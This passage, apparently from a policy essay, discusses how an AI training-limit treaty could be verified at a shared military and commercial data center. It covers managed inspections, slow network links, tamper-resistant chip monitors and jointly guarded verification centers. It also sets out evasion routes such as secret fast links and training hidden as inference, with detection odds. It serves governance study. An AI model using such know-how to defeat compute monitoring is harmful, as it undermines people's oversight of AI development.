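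The objection is weaker if the end of an exclusion means only that inspectors may visit, because the ministry would keep its building, chips and staff. Governments already set different time limits for a site's use and its exemptions. The Federal Register's *Public Land Order No. 7960* (2025) extended the US Air Force's use of 1,979 acres that support the Nevada Test and Training Range by 20 years. The waste-law exemption for Groom Lake, by contrast, never lasted more than one year at a time.

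The chips in a data center are also replaced more often than the building. Scher and colleagues put the typical life of AI chips at only a few years. A three-year exclusion could end when the ministry replaced its chips, so that inspectors could check the empty hall and install new meters. Until then, reviewers could read the meters every month, and the exclusion would end early if readings were missing for more than the permitted hours.

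Some ministries would say that they cannot afford to separate secret work from the rest by the first renewal. Under American waste law, the president may not exempt a site for lack of money unless he has specifically asked Congress for the funds and Congress has failed to provide them. A similar rule could allow Party A one extension if its ministry had requested the money for a separate hall and could show a construction contract.

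A ministry would probably worry more about a rival's veto than about the deadline. Countries that voted on methyl bromide for strawberries had little to gain from ruining another country's harvest, but a military rival could refuse every renewal just to get its inspectors inside. Limiting votes to narrow factual questions, such as whether the meter readings match the declared use, would reduce this danger. A neutral technical panel could decide when the parties disagreed. If the panel missed its deadline, the exclusion might continue for another 30 days and then end, so Party A would gain at most a month by stalling.

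## Graded inspection in place of exclusion

Every eligibility test examined so far leaves a state or firm some way to relabel commercial training. One response is to exclude no site and keep sensitive sites under routine inspection by less intrusive means. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues takes this approach.

### Article VII(5) of the Scher draft

Article VII of the draft lists methods for continuous on-site verification, including inspectors, cameras, power sensors and reruns of declared workloads. Paragraph 5 lets the treaty's technical body vary the mix by site, depending on how likely the operator is to use the chips for AI and how sensitive the site is for national security. A more sensitive site might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security when they enter.

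Scher and colleagues give a practical reason and a political one for monitoring some sites more closely than others. A large data center that used to train frontier models could contribute most to a forbidden run, so it may need closer monitoring. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring, even of computers that have nothing to do with AI, so monitoring their sites less closely makes the agreement easier for them to accept. The technical body would still have to verify that no dangerous AI work was happening at these sites.

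Unequal treatment could hurt the agreement if states see it as unfair, and some probably would. The United States and China probably have the most secret data centers, and the draft gives each a veto. A country without secret sites would face full inspection everywhere under rules that those two control.

The two criteria also conflict at the sites that matter most. The ministry's hall on Party A's campus is sensitive, which calls for lighter inspection, but it is also full of AI chips, which calls for closer inspection. The draft doesn't rank the criteria, but under paragraph 3, if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about a site, the operator must switch the chips off and let inspectors verify that they stay off. A ministry therefore gains nothing by making its hall impossible to check.

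### Managed access to a data hall

The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for managed access during challenge inspections. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a limited number of rooms at random. At the ministry's hall, staff would clear the screens, cover labels and lead inspectors along a fixed route. The inspectors would count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and trace the network cables without seeing any code or data.

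*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labor and cannot provide continuous monitoring. A visit therefore doesn't show what the chips do after the inspectors leave.

Inspectors can partly answer that question from the cables if the hall uses the 128-chip groups that Scher and Thiergart describe, with only slow links between groups. Groups training a model together would have to keep exchanging gradients, the corrections to the model's parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, Scher and Thiergart calculate that each group would send 131 gigabytes of gradients per second during training, but only 85 kilobytes of text per second during inference. They then reduce the training figure 10,000-fold, to 13.1 megabytes per second, because newer training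 methods need far less traffic. Under a limit of 125 kilobytes per second, the groups could still run inference, but training across them would be about 100 times slower.

Loading the model through such a link would take about 75 days, so the operator would need a switch that opened a fast link, perhaps once every 48 hours. A camera would have to monitor the switch.

If the limit on link speed worked as intended, a run of 10^26 FLOP in the ministry's hall would take more than six years instead of 23 days, but a run of 10^24 FLOP, the draft's training limit, would take only 23 days. Slow links are therefore a good check only if a treaty's training limit is well above the draft's.

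Inspectors wouldn't have to trace every cable. The hall would have about 390 groups. If the ministry secretly joined 40 of them with fast links, it would have 5,120 connected chips and could reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two days. Inspectors who examined 20 groups at random would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 40, provided the ministry had no time to remove the links first.

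### Hardware that reports only whether a rule was kept

Tamper-resistant hardware could monitor compliance between visits. In the design that Aarne and Petrie discuss, a small security processor sits beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure and checks the chip's activity against the treaty's rules. If someone opens the enclosure, the device disables itself. At the end of each month, the processors in the ministry's hall could produce a signed statement that no training run had exceeded the limit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a military data center could have no outside connection and release only minimal statements of this kind.

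Some parts of the design already exist. Nvidia's H100 has a secure mode that keeps a computation private and proves which program ran, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that current versions would withstand a state that physically possesses the chip. Engineers still have to build a processor that rival states trust and an enclosure that those states cannot open without being detected. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that the full design would take two to five years, though engineers might design and test one version for existing chips in less than two. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, and their best estimate for on-chip mechanisms was still two to five years.

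Simpler devices could monitor the chips from outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests whether the electric current a chip draws matches the job its operator has declared. Its data include training hidden inside declared inference, the evasion inspectors would most need to catch. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway on the cable between a data center and the outside world, which would record traffic for both sides to verify later. The current measurements come from one model of chip, and the gateway is a schematic design. Baker and colleagues expect states could get around both on-chip and external devices until research advances substantially.

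### Checks in a jointly verified data center

Some rules are too complicated for a small processor to check. Harack and colleagues would check them in a separate data center that both sides have inspected and continue to guard together, preferably in a neutral country. For a training run in the ministry's hall, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. During training, equipment that both sides have inspected produces hashes of the code, the data and the saved copies of the model. The rival receives only the hashes.
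2. The ministry brings encrypted copies of the records to the joint data center, where nothing enters or leaves unless both sides agree.
3. Computers there confirm that the records match the hashes.
4. A program that both sides have approved works out the size of the run and repeats parts of it.
5. The computers release one bit of information, which means that the ministry either kept or broke the rule, and then erase the records.

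If the treaty limits only the size of training runs, the program in step 4 can be public, since it mostly does arithmetic. A treaty that required testing models for dangerous abilities would be harder to check. The rival would want to keep its tests secret so that Party A couldn't train a model to pass them, while Party A would worry about what the tests could reveal. Harack and colleagues give the example of a test of whether a military model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern, which could expose a weakness in the army's defenses.

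Harack and colleagues suggest that people from neutral states might examine such tests, or examine the model itself when the computers cannot settle a dispute. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments study their source code in controlled rooms. But those firms want to reassure customers, whereas an assessor in the joint data center might learn a rival's military secrets, and no one can erase a person's memory. Harack and colleagues therefore consider barring assessors from jobs with governments and major AI firms for some years. In extreme cases, assessors might have to live in isolation for years, which they think would be unworkable in most situations.

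States could start building a joint data center now, but Harack and colleagues warn that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. The table compares how ready each method is, with estimates in years from Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could show about the ministry's hall | What still has to be built | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Number of chips and how they are connected | Agreed rules for visits | Available now |
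| Slow links between groups of chips | That no large run used many groups | Special network switches and cameras | 1–2 years |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Whether each run stayed within the limit | Trusted processors and enclosures | 2–5 years |
| Jointly verified data center | Whether a run met more complicated rules | A building secure against both sides | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in these figures, which assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Harack and colleagues similarly conclude that rules on data center computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. None of the AI agreements of 2026 commits a government to such an effort.

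### Keeping AI chips away from military sites

States could avoid some of these problems by keeping AI chips away from military secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that an inspector learns very little by walking past a row of AI servers but may learn a lot by walking past an advanced weapon. If the two share a base, the state has a legitimate reason to keep inspectors away from the servers. Scher and Thiergart think states could separate AI data centers from sensitive military facilities in one to two years.

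The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and asks states to avoid mixing AI chips with unrelated computers, though its commentary says this isn't strictly necessary. Separation is cheapest before construction, but the US Army plans to put commercial data centers on its bases. At Fort Bliss, a separate gate and road for the data center might be enough, and would be much easier than moving 3 gigawatts of computing after a treaty took effect.

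Armed forces may object that a separate, well-known site is easier to bomb. Harack and colleagues outline an alternative for them, a data center in a standard shipping container. Both sides would inspect and seal it at a joint facility, and its owner would then move it to a secret location. Signals from the container would show that no one had opened it and that its chips were following the rules. If the signals stopped, the owner would have to bring it back for inspection.

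Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative. A rival might set off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and work out the container's location from when its sensors reacted. Broken chips would also have to wait for the next trip to the joint facility. Still, the idea suits an arrangement they describe, in which armed forces run finished models in hidden containers and train new ones only at large, known sites. Hidden containers would then protect the computing an army needs in wartime without hiding a frontier training run.

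### Espionage and military refusal

A device that monitors everything a chip does would be well suited to spying. Aarne and Petrie take this risk seriously, citing the suspicion that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They propose that rival states design the hardware together and justify every choice, to make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. If the states couldn't cooperate that closely, each could supply its own security processor, and a statement would be accepted only if both processors confirmed it.

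Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, examining one device in every thousand would give a 63% chance of finding at least one of them. Aarne and Petrie think even a 10% increase in cost might be tolerable. The chips in the ministry's hall are worth about $1.5 billion, so at 10% the extra hardware would cost about $150 million.

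A ministry may fear sabotage more than spying. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows mechanisms that would let the treaty's executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. No general would want to depend on such chips in a war. Baker and colleagues urge caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. At military sites, a treaty would do better to use hardware that can report a violation but cannot stop the chips. The other parties would lose a quick remedy but have a better chance of getting the hardware installed.

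Some ministries would refuse even that. The draft would then require them to switch off their chips. A major military power is unlikely to accept this while the alternatives to foreign inspectors are still years away. The political problem with graded inspection is therefore worst at the start, when the least intrusive methods are also the least reliable.

### The case against AI arms control

Some critics think no form of inspection would make an AI treaty worth signing. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign and cheat, while American courts would make American firms comply. They add that China would benefit from slowing the United States, because China is behind in advanced models and chips. They would rather the United States deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise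 for as long as it can, which might be five to ten years.

They also consider verification impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". (According to a footnote, the AI model Claude wrote most of the section that contains this argument.) The argument is sound for rules about how people use a model, which graded inspection would do little to enforce. It is weaker for a limit on the size of training runs, because a large run occupies thousands of connected chips for hours or days.

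Dodge and Hochberg's own policy also depends on knowing where chips go. They cite fraud charges in Singapore over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services, as proof that no one could enforce a treaty. The same leaks also undermine export controls.

Dodge and Hochberg's argument about unequal compliance is harder to answer. Inspectors and sealed hardware would make a treaty less dependent on Chinese courts, but only at declared sites. They also point out that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did nothing effective about it. Even a perfectly reliable report from the ministry's hall would be useless if no government was willing to act on it.

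The two sides disagree most deeply about the value of a lead in AI. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead, because they see superintelligence as a danger no matter who builds it. Dodge and Hochberg see AI mainly as a source of national power, so they think the United States should protect its lead. A government that shares Dodge and Hochberg's view will not accept foreign equipment in its military data centers, however little the equipment reveals.

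### Who qualifies for lighter inspection

Graded inspection still raises the eligibility question, since someone has to decide which sites get lighter inspection. Article VII(5) refers to sensitivity without defining it. Party A could call its whole campus sensitive because the ministry uses 10% of it, and the firm would support the claim because foreign inspectors might learn its trade secrets. Every test of purpose, ownership or military share could be reused to decide which sites qualify for lighter inspection, with the same loopholes.

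But the firm would gain less from passing the test. An exclusion would free it from routine inspections for forbidden models. Lighter inspection would give it more privacy without letting it break the limit, because checks on its hardware would still have to show whether it had trained such a model.

A calculation by Harack and colleagues helps to compare the two mistakes. If a cheat has a 20% chance of defeating one check and a 5% chance of defeating another, and the checks are independent, the chance of defeating both is 1%. Suppose the first check is automated monitoring on Party A's campus and the second is inspection by people with full access. A forbidden run would have a 1% chance of escaping ordinary inspection, which uses both. If the technical body wrongly gave the firm's halls lighter treatment, with only automated checks, the chance would rise to 20%. If it wrongly excluded the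 halls, routine inspection would always miss the run.

These percentages are illustrative, and the comparison depends on the automated checks working. With 2026 technology, a site with no inspectors and easily fooled sensors would effectively be excluded. Before reducing physical access to a site, the technical body could require that engineers from rival states try and fail to defeat the replacement equipment.

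Underestimating the hall's sensitivity would harm the ministry more than overestimating it, because if the technical body made that mistake, foreign inspectors might see something that Party A could never make secret again. A generous exclusion would have avoided that risk, which is why a ministry may prefer exclusion even if it has no treaty violation to hide.

On Party A's campus, the firm's halls would get ordinary inspection. The ministry's hall would get managed visits, slow links and, when available, hardware that reports whether any run has exceeded the limit. If military and commercial jobs shared the same chips, the hardware could apply the limit to every run without identifying the customer. The ministry wouldn't have to move its work, and no one would have to calculate the campus's military share. But until that hardware exists, a shared campus would need either inspectors who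 might see military work or a separate hall for the ministry.
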